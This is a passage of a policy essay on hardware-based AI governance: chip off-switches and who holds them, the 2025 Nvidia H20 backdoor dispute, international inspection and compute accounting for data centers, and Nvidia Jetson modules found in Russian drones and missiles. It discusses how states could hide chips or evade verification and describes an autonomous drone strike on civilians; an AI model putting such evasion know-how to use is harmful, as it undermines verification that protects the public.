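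This trend weakens limits on training but makes hardware more important for the user. On a gaming card that produces 50 tokens a second, a 20,000-token answer takes almost seven minutes. A problem that takes 1,000 attempts of that length would occupy the card for more than four and a half days. Long answers also need more working memory. By Epoch AI's figures, the 30-billion-weight model would no longer fit on a 32 GB card unless its memory use were reduced further. Barnett therefore sees a possible role for controls. If a model becomes dangerous only with a very large amount of computation at inference, the user may need a cluster that governments already monitor.

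### What still takes a large cluster

The amount of hardware a model needs depends as much on how many people use it as on its size. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it introduced Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A government that wanted to give such a model to millions of soldiers and officials would have the same problem, and export controls could make it worse.

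Krywko adds that publishing the weights could help Moonshot AI by letting other companies run the model on their own machines. Ordinary customers would still use the model through data centers, where a provider could suspend an account. But users could choose among many providers, and a single provider with lax checks would be enough to make suspensions ineffective. A user who needs only one private copy can avoid providers altogether by buying two servers.

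In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a set of slides for the World Bank, Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT, says the future of controls depends on how good small models become. If only big models have advanced capabilities, he says, a few companies or countries will dominate, and protecting the models' weights from theft will be crucial. If small models gain those capabilities too, developing countries will get better tools, but so will cybercriminals. Current evidence is closer to the second case for tasks that small models already do well, and to the first for long, difficult work that still needs the largest models.

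Even a temporary lead for closed models can help defenders. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Open models were about half a year behind, so software companies had some months to find and fix flaws before anyone could download a similarly capable model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

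The value of that time depends on how defenders use it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A company that had already delivered its fixes would be safe from such an attack, but one that took months would have wasted much of the delay. A delay helps even less when defenders can't fix anything in the meantime. For example, if a model can already identify vehicles well enough for use in a weapon, withholding a better one for six months won't make the vehicles harder to recognize.

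## Who may hold the off-switch

An off-switch gives its holder power over a machine that someone else owns, often in another country. Even if engineers built one that nobody could remove, governments would still have to decide who should hold it, and buyers would have to accept their decision. The holder would also have to be willing to use the switch when doing so costs money or upsets an ally.

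### The possible holders

The manufacturer is the simplest choice, because it already signs the chip's firmware and could sign licenses too. It could stop renewing licenses for a customer that resold chips to a foreign army. It could also use this power against a customer that bought a competitor's product. But cutting off customers is expensive. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) puts Nvidia's sales of licensed data center products to China at $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended October 25, 2026. A company may also disagree with its own government about military use, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon.

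The exporting country's government could order the manufacturer to let licenses lapse. That would disable chips that a foreign army had bought through a front company, but the government could also disable a hospital's chips during a trade dispute. Its policy may also change quickly, and it might bargain over the off-switch as the United States has bargained over chip sales. The United States blocked sales of one Nvidia chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Later that year, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 under an arrangement that included a 25 percent tariff.

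Many buyers would find it more acceptable for their own government to hold the switch. It could disable stolen chips or chips that a gang was running in a warehouse. But it would have no reason to stop its own army, and a repressive government could use the switch against a newspaper or an opposition party.

Several governments could instead share the power, or give it to an international body. Ansari describes Haydn Belfield's proposal for an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and a Secure Chips Agreement modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Another proposal, the "Global Compute Pause Button", combines caps on computation with offline licenses and chip registries. All of these are still concepts or in early negotiation. An agency that held license keys would have a power the IAEA lacks, since the IAEA can report a violation but can't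 shut down a country's reactors.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with US limits on exports to China. In 2025 the chip became the subject of a public dispute about off-switches, although nobody has shown that it contains one.

The Chip Security Act, which proposed tracking exported chips, reached Congress in May 2025, while the US was banning H20 sales. The Trump administration lifted the ban in mid-July. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security warned on WeChat that foreign chips might contain deliberate "backdoors", hidden ways to get around a device's security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The ministry suggested that people in key confidential positions could use Chinese chips. Days later, the White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location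 verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on July 31 to explain the security risks of its H20 chip and provide supporting documents, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2025). The regulator mentioned the American lawmakers' call for tracking. It also said that, according to US AI experts, Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were already mature. It didn't name the experts or include test results in its statement.

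US lawmakers did want tracking, as the regulator said, but their proposal covered future chips and isn't evidence about chips already on sale. Tracking was at least technically plausible. In *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, Kellerman describes a start-up's demonstration that an Nvidia H100 could reveal its position to within 500 kilometers by exchanging pings with Google data centers. For remote shutdown, however, Ansari still rated off-switches inside the chip as lacking a working prototype in April 2026, eight months after the regulator called the technology mature.

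Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson said the company's chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). Nvidia has a great deal to lose, and outsiders can't fully check its denial without access to the chip's design. But the regulator had published nothing to support its accusation.

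#### Nvidia's case against kill switches

After the denial, Nvidia published a general argument against such features, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Its processors are in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, so anyone who gained control of a built-in switch could do great damage. The company called such switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and cited the Clipper chip's failure as a warning.

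Some policymakers compared a chip's off-switch to the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Nvidia rejected the comparison because a phone's owner chooses to use those features and controls them. It said a hardwired switch was more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

Part of this argument is about secret backdoors, which the main licensing proposals don't call for. Nvidia's point about control is harder to answer, because a buyer who has paid for a licensed chip still needs someone else's permission to use it.

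Nvidia has since partly abandoned its preference for optional software and decided to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds outside the United States. The tool monitors chips and isn't known to shut them down, so the decision doesn't contradict the 2025 denial.

### What happened to Chinese purchases

A summons isn't a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely maximum fine at only 500,000 yuan for a company. The larger threat was a formal cybersecurity review. In 2023 the US memory maker Micron failed one, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove its products. Private companies became cautious about Micron too.

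No such review of Nvidia had begun at the time of the summons, but official pressure grew in August. The Communist Party newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. On August 10 a social media account linked to the state broadcaster called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media* (2025) quotes the account's conclusion that consumers "have the option not to buy it".

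Two days later, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the authorities had sent notices discouraging companies from using the chip. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work, where a foreign off-switch would worry a government most. But the report relies on unnamed sources, and Beijing may have had other reasons for the notices.

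The sales figures can't settle the question. *Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* (Paoli, 2025) reported that Nvidia sold no H20s to customers in China in its second quarter. But that quarter ended four days before the summons, and the US ban had been in force for most of it.

The United States eased its licensing policy for Nvidia's H200 chip in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports. By November, according to Reuters reporting relayed by AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China.

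Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers gained from the change. Jensen Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before US export controls (*Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). By June 2026, Chinese chipmakers, led by Huawei, had overtaken Nvidia there.

The evidence links talk of kill switches to Nvidia's loss of this market but does not establish it as the cause. Fortune (2025) connected the officials' security questions to the American discussions, which the regulator itself cited. Beijing also had an industrial motive. Feldgoise, the CSET researcher, thinks it would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). National pride may have played a part too. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese skepticism about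 the H20 rose after two members of Trump's cabinet publicly described the chip as far from advanced.

Chinese companies seem less worried than their government. They kept buying H200s when they could, and Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia chips, possibly in data centers abroad. A company that badly needs computing power may accept the risk of a foreign switch, but its government may not, especially for military work, and can block the purchase. Even before any law required tracking or switches, the proposals for them gave Beijing a public argument for blocking purchases.

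### Sovereignty and abuse

Jai Vipra, a technology policy researcher, doesn't think better security would make these controls acceptable. In *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, Vipra warns of "function creep", in which a government extends a power beyond its original purpose. Vipra gives the example of facial recognition, which police may introduce to find missing children and then use for mass surveillance. Similarly, a government might introduce a chip lock to stop a weapons program and later use it against a domestic critic or a favored company's competitors.

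Companies could abuse the power too. Vipra compares chip licenses to the digital locks on films and software, which have made it harder for consumers to change providers and for archives to preserve old works. A chipmaker that could set conditions on use after the sale might decide which laboratories could train a model, or even what kind of model. This is a serious concern in a market with few suppliers, where a customer that disliked the conditions would have little choice.

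Kellerman is more concerned about power shifting to the United States. As introduced, the Chip Security Act would have let the Commerce Department verify who owned exported chips and record their locations and users. Kellerman thinks the US government could plausibly order companies to disable chips remotely in wartime, although the House version can't be read as requiring a kill switch.

Kellerman borrows the idea of "weaponized interdependence" from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that a state in control of a central point in an economic network can use it to coerce others. The United States did this to Huawei in 2020, when it threatened to cut off foreign chipmakers from American software and equipment if they kept supplying the company. An off-switch would extend such pressure from future deliveries to machines the buyer has already installed and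 paid for.

Both critics expect buyers to look for alternatives. Vipra argues that if AI is as valuable as supporters of controls believe, restricting chips gives China a very strong incentive to build its own. China, India and the European Union have supported RISC-V, an open standard for the basic instructions a processor follows, to reduce their dependence on foreign companies.

But a strong motive doesn't guarantee quick success. Kellerman notes that the EU committed €43 billion to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 percent by 2030 and was on course for only 11.7 percent. So for some years, most countries would probably have to choose between accepting a lock and having fewer advanced chips. China has made more progress and has more reason to refuse, so a lock imposed by Washington could apply mainly to friendly countries. Vipra adds that governments and companies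 would keep their new powers over users even if the controls didn't restrain the countries they targeted.

### Four ways to limit the holder's power

One reply to these objections is to let the licensing authority act only against stolen or smuggled chips, or only against very large clusters. Such narrow rules would protect ordinary users only until someone changed them. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, want the hardware to accept secure updates and adapt to "evolving policy needs". An update could fix a security flaw or remove a bad rule, but it could also give the lock a purpose that the buyer never agreed to, which is what Vipra fears.

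Ammann and Dalrymple also favor published designs, and recommend a three-year open research program costing about $30 million. Publication would make spying harder, but buyers would still need evidence that the chips they received matched the published design. Vipra adds that other countries couldn't verify whether the United States was also making chips without the lock for its own use.

Private proofs of compliance would limit what the authority learns. A chip could, for example, prove that a model had passed a particular safety test without revealing the model. Ammann and Dalrymple compare this to an odometer, which lets a used-car buyer check how far the car has traveled. Such proofs would address much of the objection about surveillance, but a hostile authority could still withhold a license from someone who had complied with every rule.

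Joint approval deals with that danger more directly. Each government would hold part of the signing key, and only a set number of them together could produce a valid license. Cryptographers call this a threshold signature. If there are n governments and a license needs k of them, then:

refusals needed to stop the chips = n − k + 1

For five governments, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed for a license | Refusals that stop the chips | Key parts a thief needs |
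|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures gives the best protection against forgery, but it lets any one government shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough, no government can shut down the chips alone, but each can keep its own army's smuggled chips running. Requiring three of the five avoids both problems, although three allies could then act against the other two. The United States and China would each be reluctant to join a group in which the other side had a majority.

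The governments could reverse the rule, so that chips run by default and stop only when several governments sign an order. That would prevent one government from causing a shutdown by doing nothing, but the chip's holder could block the order. Expiring licenses avoid that weakness, but they give power to any group large enough to prevent renewal.

### Locks that owners accept

People already accept many locks and checks that help them keep control of their own property. Phone owners use remote locking to protect themselves from thieves, and cloud companies check the firmware on their chips for tampering. Owners are more likely to resist a lock that lets a seller or a foreign government take control away from them.

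Armed forces also accept locks, even on their most important weapons. A permissive action link is a coded device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. President Kennedy ordered these links for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied forces were expected to use some of those weapons in a war. The United States still owned the weapons and controlled the codes, so the links helped it keep control of its arsenal, including against misuse by its own soldiers or an ally's.

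This precedent shows that a government can build a lock into military equipment and still rely on the equipment in a crisis. It also suggests that an army might accept locked AI chips if its own government held the keys, because an enemy would get less use out of captured chips. But such a lock wouldn't limit the army's own use of AI.

An exported chip differs from a nuclear weapon because the buyer owns it and a foreign government could hold the keys. It is also harder to protect, because the buyer controls the building and can choose who examines the hardware, whereas soldiers guard nuclear weapons closely. The success of permissive action links is therefore weak evidence that a lock on a chip would survive in the hands of a hostile army.

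The F-35, an American fighter jet that many allies fly, is a closer comparison. Kellerman reports that it has no kill switch, although rumors that the United States could disable it remotely worried European buyers. But the jet depends on maintenance, software updates and intelligence that pass through the United States, and a former US defense official told Farrell and Newman that Washington could block them. Allies bought the aircraft anyway, so some armed forces will accept considerable foreign control in exchange for better equipment. However, they were buying from an ally, and a Chinese or Russian commander would have much less reason to trust an American lock.

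## Inspecting data centers under an agreement between states

Rival states could agree to the same limits on AI and inspect each other's data centers, instead of relying on an off-switch that one government controls. Each would give up some secrecy in return for evidence that the others were complying. The most detailed proposals come from researchers who fear that a future model could cause a catastrophe, so these proposals mainly restrict training. They would do much less to restrict an army that already has the model it wants.

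### From declared chips to a shutdown

Barnett describes an agreement that would forbid training above a set amount of computation but let people keep using existing models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, catalog ways to check such a rule for the same organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Put together, the two accounts give roughly this sequence:

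1. Each state declares its AI chips and moves every cluster above a certain size into data centers that inspectors can monitor.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory, so that they go only to monitored sites.
3. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras.
4. Records and monitoring equipment show whether the chips are doing forbidden training.
5. If the states don't trust the monitoring, they turn the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it.

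Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers, because only a few factories make the chips. A hidden data center can be hard to find, and distributed training could split the work among many small ones. Counting chips and installing cameras requires no new technology, but the inspected state has to let the inspectors in.

Suppose sales records show that a country has bought a million chips, and inspectors count 950,000. The other 50,000 may have worn out, or the government may be hiding them. Smuggled chips are harder to account for because they may not appear in any sales record. If the estimate of 450,000 chips smuggled into China is roughly right, China could leave many chips out of its declaration without contradicting the sales records.

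Barnett thinks newly made chips are much easier to track than those already sold, and warns that a state expecting a ban might stockpile chips first. Governments could make later tracking easier by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent from large data centers.

#### Accounting for the hours

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to establish what the chips are doing. Under compute accounting, as Scher and Thiergart apply it to treaties, the operator records each chip's work and inspectors check the records. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained hours remain for a forbidden training run:

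share of hours to verify = 1 − (chip-hours a forbidden run needs ÷ chip-hours available)

By the figures Heim and colleagues used, a run of 10^26 operations takes 60,000 H100s 90 days, or about 130 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to verify more than 85 percent of them to rule out a hidden run of that size. If the limit were 10^25 operations, they would have to verify more than 98.5 percent. An operator with several sites could also spread the unverified hours among them.

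Accounting for chip-hours can't rule out a use that needs only a few chips. Even if inspectors verified 99.9 percent of the site's chip-hours, the rest would equal 100 chips running all year. If those chips were H200s, they could run six copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Inspectors could check the records by rerunning a sample of the declared work on computers that both states trust. They could also use software that classifies workloads, although Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state tries to fool the software.

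Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the data that can enter or leave a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to anything else. At 1 megabyte per second, that link could deliver about 250 answers of 1,000 tokens every second, but a 2-terabyte exchange of training results would take 23 days. They think this would require physical access to the site but only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code.

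The limit on training would have to fall as methods become more efficient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the "Compute Pause Button" proposal, calls for experts to revise the limit regularly and lower it when a model reaches the same performance with less computation. Each reduction would increase the share of hours that inspectors have to verify. Barnett would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. A government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers may also keep them out of its classified research programs.

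#### Turning the chips off

Once inspectors verify that chips are shut down, they don't have to work out what the chips are computing, because a chip without power computes nothing. Barnett treats a shutdown as a last resort, since the country would lose the economic benefits of using AI as well as the ability to train new models. Inspectors or cameras would also have to stay, because the owner could otherwise turn the chips back on.

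### What existing hardware can verify

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which agreements states could check. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss, and that armies will use AI for secret work. Scher also co-wrote this study, so its agreement with the MIRI catalog isn't independent confirmation.

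| Example of an agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data center computations | No | Yes |
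| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The agreements that states can verify now are mostly about cooperation. Restricting what a data center computes is harder, because its operator has to prove that secret work followed the rules without revealing the work. Harack and colleagues would use cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing about the file, but if the owner later produces a different file, the code won't match. The check would go as follows:

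1. While the inspected data center works, its equipment produces commitments to the code and data it uses.
2. The operator sends the code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data center that both states built and guard together.
3. The neutral center confirms that the files match the commitments and tests whether the work followed the rules.
4. The other state receives the test results but never sees the files.

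Some leading AI chips can already produce the commitments, using the same features that support trusted execution environments. This would allow a fairly quick start, but the H100 is poorly protected against tampering by its owner. Harack and colleagues therefore assume that inspectors from both sides first examine all the hardware and then monitor it continuously.

Their other approach needs new equipment on the data center's network, plus enclosures to stop data from leaving by another route. The equipment wouldn't need the most advanced chips, so rival states could make its components together in an older factory. Harack and colleagues think that designing, building and deploying devices of this kind might take as little as several months of focused work. But they also say that the cost and difficulty of using the network scheme at scale are unknown, so their estimate is best read as a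 lower bound. Building new security features into AI chips would take years, and inspectors can't check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

Both approaches depend on the neutral data center, and nobody has yet shown how to build one that would keep such sensitive files safe from everyone. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing "a tall order". Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the effort so far as the work of a small group of engineers.

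Most of the methods in the MIRI catalog also need years of development, but Scher and Thiergart argue that letting inspectors into the building can often make up for missing technology. That makes an early agreement technically possible, but it would require more foreign inspectors in sensitive places.

Barnett thinks states can't wait indefinitely to reach an agreement, and sorts 15 developments that could prevent one by how hard they would be to reverse. A government that refuses inspectors can admit them later, but large numbers of untracked chips would be difficult to recover, and more efficient training methods would be almost impossible to withdraw. Barnett concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. That uncertainty is a reason to act early, but it also makes it hard to test the warning that states could lose their chance to reach an agreement.

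### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Data centers are harder to inspect than nuclear facilities, which supporters of these agreements often cite as a precedent. A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and making weapons-grade material requires specialized plants. A chip, however, looks the same after a forbidden computation as after a permitted one. Satellite images and power lines can show that a large data center exists, but not what it is computing.

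Nuclear negotiators faced a similar problem in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides needed on-site inspections. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical calculations. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, and an AI agreement could likewise leave out military data centers.

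Later treaties went further. Under the START agreements, which Barnett cites, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But START inspectors mainly counted missiles, launchers and warheads, and didn't need to know what software the missiles ran. The International Atomic Energy Agency's full inspections apply to countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, while the United States and China keep their weapons programs closed to it. So there is little precedent for a great power letting a rival check what its military computers are doing.

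Daley considers a more modest agreement in which states declare large training runs in advance but don't cap them. A jointly run office would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and ask for access when the two didn't match. States could keep developing AI and would give up only the chance to surprise each other. However, a state that expected a lasting advantage from being first would have little reason to join, and states would learn nothing from the declarations about how their rivals' armies use older models.

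### Why military AI resists arms control

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives three reasons why military AI is hard to control. It is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, its military uses are still developing, and outsiders can't easily see what a system's software does, so they may not be able to tell by looking at a weapon whether it chooses its own targets.

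States are also reluctant to give up weapons that work well. Lamberth and Scharre point out that chemical weapons are widely condemned while global nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. They attribute the difference to nuclear weapons being more valuable to the states that have them. Many armed forces expect AI to be extremely valuable, so states may be reluctant to limit it too.

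States that write rules early can also fail to foresee how a technology will develop. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas delivered by projectiles, but Germany's first large chlorine attack used canisters. A limit on the size of training runs could also fail if armies get what they need from small models.

Inspectors could examine a weapon's software, but its owner could change the software after they left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest installing devices that report any change, or building the permitted software permanently into the hardware. The reporting devices need more development and could cause a false alarm in a crisis. If an army improved its software shortly before an expected attack, for example, its rivals might conclude that it had broken the agreement.

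States could instead regulate features that are visible from outside. To prevent swarms of AI-guided drones, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they use. Cold War treaties did something similar by limiting whole classes of missiles, because it was too hard to check which ones carried nuclear warheads. A drone ban would solve much of the inspection problem, but armies would also have to give up drones that use no AI, which makes agreement less likely.

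### Sites that states won't open

Military data centers are the hardest sites to inspect, because access that reassures a rival may also show it what to attack. Daley expects better AI analysis to make this problem worse, because it would help inspectors find violations but also infer secrets from the same records.

Barnett suggests using satellite images, power infrastructure and supply-chain records to check whether a state has diverted chips to a closed site. If inspectors knew how many chips a country had received and how many were in open data centers, the difference would be the most its army could have. This could reveal tens of thousands of missing chips, but it would not show what they were being used for, and the army could easily hide the two servers needed to run a large open-weight model.

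Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centers away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing secret weapons. That would help protect secrets near the data center, but not secret computation inside it.

Another proposal is to research data centers in shipping containers, which an army could move to undisclosed places while monitoring continued. This would address the fear that inspectors will pass on a data center's location to someone who might attack it. The army would still need to ensure that the monitoring equipment didn't reveal where the container was. Nobody has demonstrated such a system.

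In principle, the neutral data center could check military work without showing it to the other side. But an army would have to send its most sensitive files, even if encrypted, to a building its rival helps run. Few generals would agree to that for a program that helps choose targets, and according to the study, detailed rules for weapons would probably meet political resistance.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

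In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that doesn't need inspectors. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals could sabotage the attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks on training and going as far as physical attacks on data centers. Each state would hold back because it expected the others to respond. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

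The main objection is that the threat of military force may not be believable. Barnett notes that leaders might be unwilling to commit to using it, which would weaken deterrence. An attack on a data center in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also be worried enough to enforce the restraint. That is plausible for a model that leaders consider a threat to their country's survival, but much less so for the ordinary military use of an existing model, because hardly any government would risk a war to stop a rival's army from analyzing drone footage.

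### Talks between governments in 2026

The United States and China began building an official dialogue on AI in 2026, but public accounts of it describe communication rather than inspection. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal did not include export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

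Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks in November, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. According to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered these steps important.

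Bessent said on November 10 that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Neither the alert channel nor the planned exchange lets either government check what the other tells it, but both fit Barnett's advice to begin with shared information, which might include the locations of major data centers.

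The two presidents then met in Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation" should start without a human. The narrower version would not cover smaller operations, and Reuters mentions no inspections or other means of verification. Even an inspector inside a command center might struggle to tell whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

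## How far the controls reach military use

An army may run AI inside a drone, in its own data center, on a laboratory's supercomputer or on machines rented from a company abroad. Hardware controls affect each of these differently. Export rules that delay a supercomputer by years may not affect a drone at all, and a foreign provider that can cut off an army's access overnight cannot stop a model the army runs on its own machines. To limit any of these uses, someone must control the hardware, be able to find and stop it, and have both the right and the will to do so.

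### AI aboard weapons

Most of the public evidence about the computers inside AI-guided weapons comes from Ukraine, whose specialists take apart the Russian drones and missiles they recover. They report that several contained the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer made for robots and other machines that must interpret camera images on the spot.

Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026), from a Ukrainian military news site, covers four types of weapon. One is the V2U, a strike drone with a wingspan of about 1.2 meters that carries up to 3.5 kilograms. Its Chinese-made computer, built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, recognizes objects and can steer the drone toward a target. In June 2025 specialists found a similar module in a version of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136 drone. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly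 next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports a Ukrainian general's claim that another Shahed version, the MS001, also contains one.

Russia tested a more independent system on its Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. In many AI-guided drones, an operator picks the target and the software only keeps the drone on course for the last stretch. With these Molniyas, Ukrainian specialists say, the operator chose an area or a general target, and the drone picked the object to hit. On July 6 one of them flew at a petrol station, probably aiming for its propane tanks, and killed three people. The drone's module wasn't encrypted, so the specialists could examine its software, which its makers had trained to recognize petrol station equipment, among other things. Experts told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone of this kind killing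 civilians.

A month later, on August 12, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported a Jetson Orin module in the S-71M, an air-launched cruise missile. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of AI. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* matches the markings to the Orin NX version and puts the missile's range at 300 kilometers. It dates the module to October 2025, while Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* gives March 2025. Both dates are well after the United States imposed chip restrictions on Russia in 2022.

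The evidence for the missile find comes only from Ukrainian intelligence, an agency of a government at war, and its announcement ends with a call for stronger sanctions. The agency did publish a photograph of the module, and Nvidia didn't dispute the find when it replied. The account of the Molniya also depends on Ukrainian specialists, although foreign journalists have interviewed them. TechRadar pointed out in *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was in the drone. But Ukraine has reported the same product in several types of weapon over more than a year, so a single mistaken identification is unlikely to explain the reports.

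#### A $249 module on open sale

The Jetson Orin in the V2U costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*. The missile's version is more powerful and probably costs more. The United States controls exports of AI accelerators but not of hardware that can run models locally, according to Shilov's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (2026).

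A shop in most countries can therefore sell a Jetson to a student or a hobbyist without a license. Russia is an exception. Brian Burke, a lawyer quoted in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), says that most chip sales to Russia are illegal or need a license, which officials often refuse.

The module is also far below the performance levels that concern export officials. Their "total processing performance" score multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. HotHardware gives the missile's module a top speed of 157 trillion operations per second. If that figure is for 8-bit numbers, the score is at most:

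157 × 8 = 1,256

The 2026 US rule on sales to China uses a threshold of 21,000, about 17 times the Jetson's figure. A threshold low enough to cover the Jetson would also cover ordinary gaming computers.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that Jetson Orin modules are consumer products for students, developers and startups, and that it doesn't sell them in Russia. It said that many resellers offer used ones and that "we cannot track products after they are sold". Fleet Intelligence doesn't help here, because someone who buys a few used modules from a reseller doesn't need a good relationship with Nvidia.

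Governments could put more pressure on distributors, as TechRadar suggests. Ukrainians injured in Russian strikes have sued three American chipmakers and a distributor in Texas. Either approach could make the modules harder to get, but even at ten times the list price, a $249 module would cost about $2,500, which is very little for a cruise missile. The market is also enormous, with companies selling nearly a trillion chips of all kinds each year, according to Gerut. Gerut also reports that a Ukrainian government agency has counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them American.

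An expiring license on the module wouldn't help much. A farm robot may work for weeks without a network connection, so its license would have to last at least that long, but a one-way drone needs its computer for only a single flight. A remote command wouldn't help either if the weapon isn't set up to receive one. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes a Swedish start-up's drone that uses a small model to select and bomb targets without human input or outside communication.

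Data center controls are unlikely to stop an army from training a model that only has to recognize vehicles or fuel tanks. Such a model is tiny compared with a leading language model, and an army can train it on a few chips.

### Analysis and planning on an army's own systems

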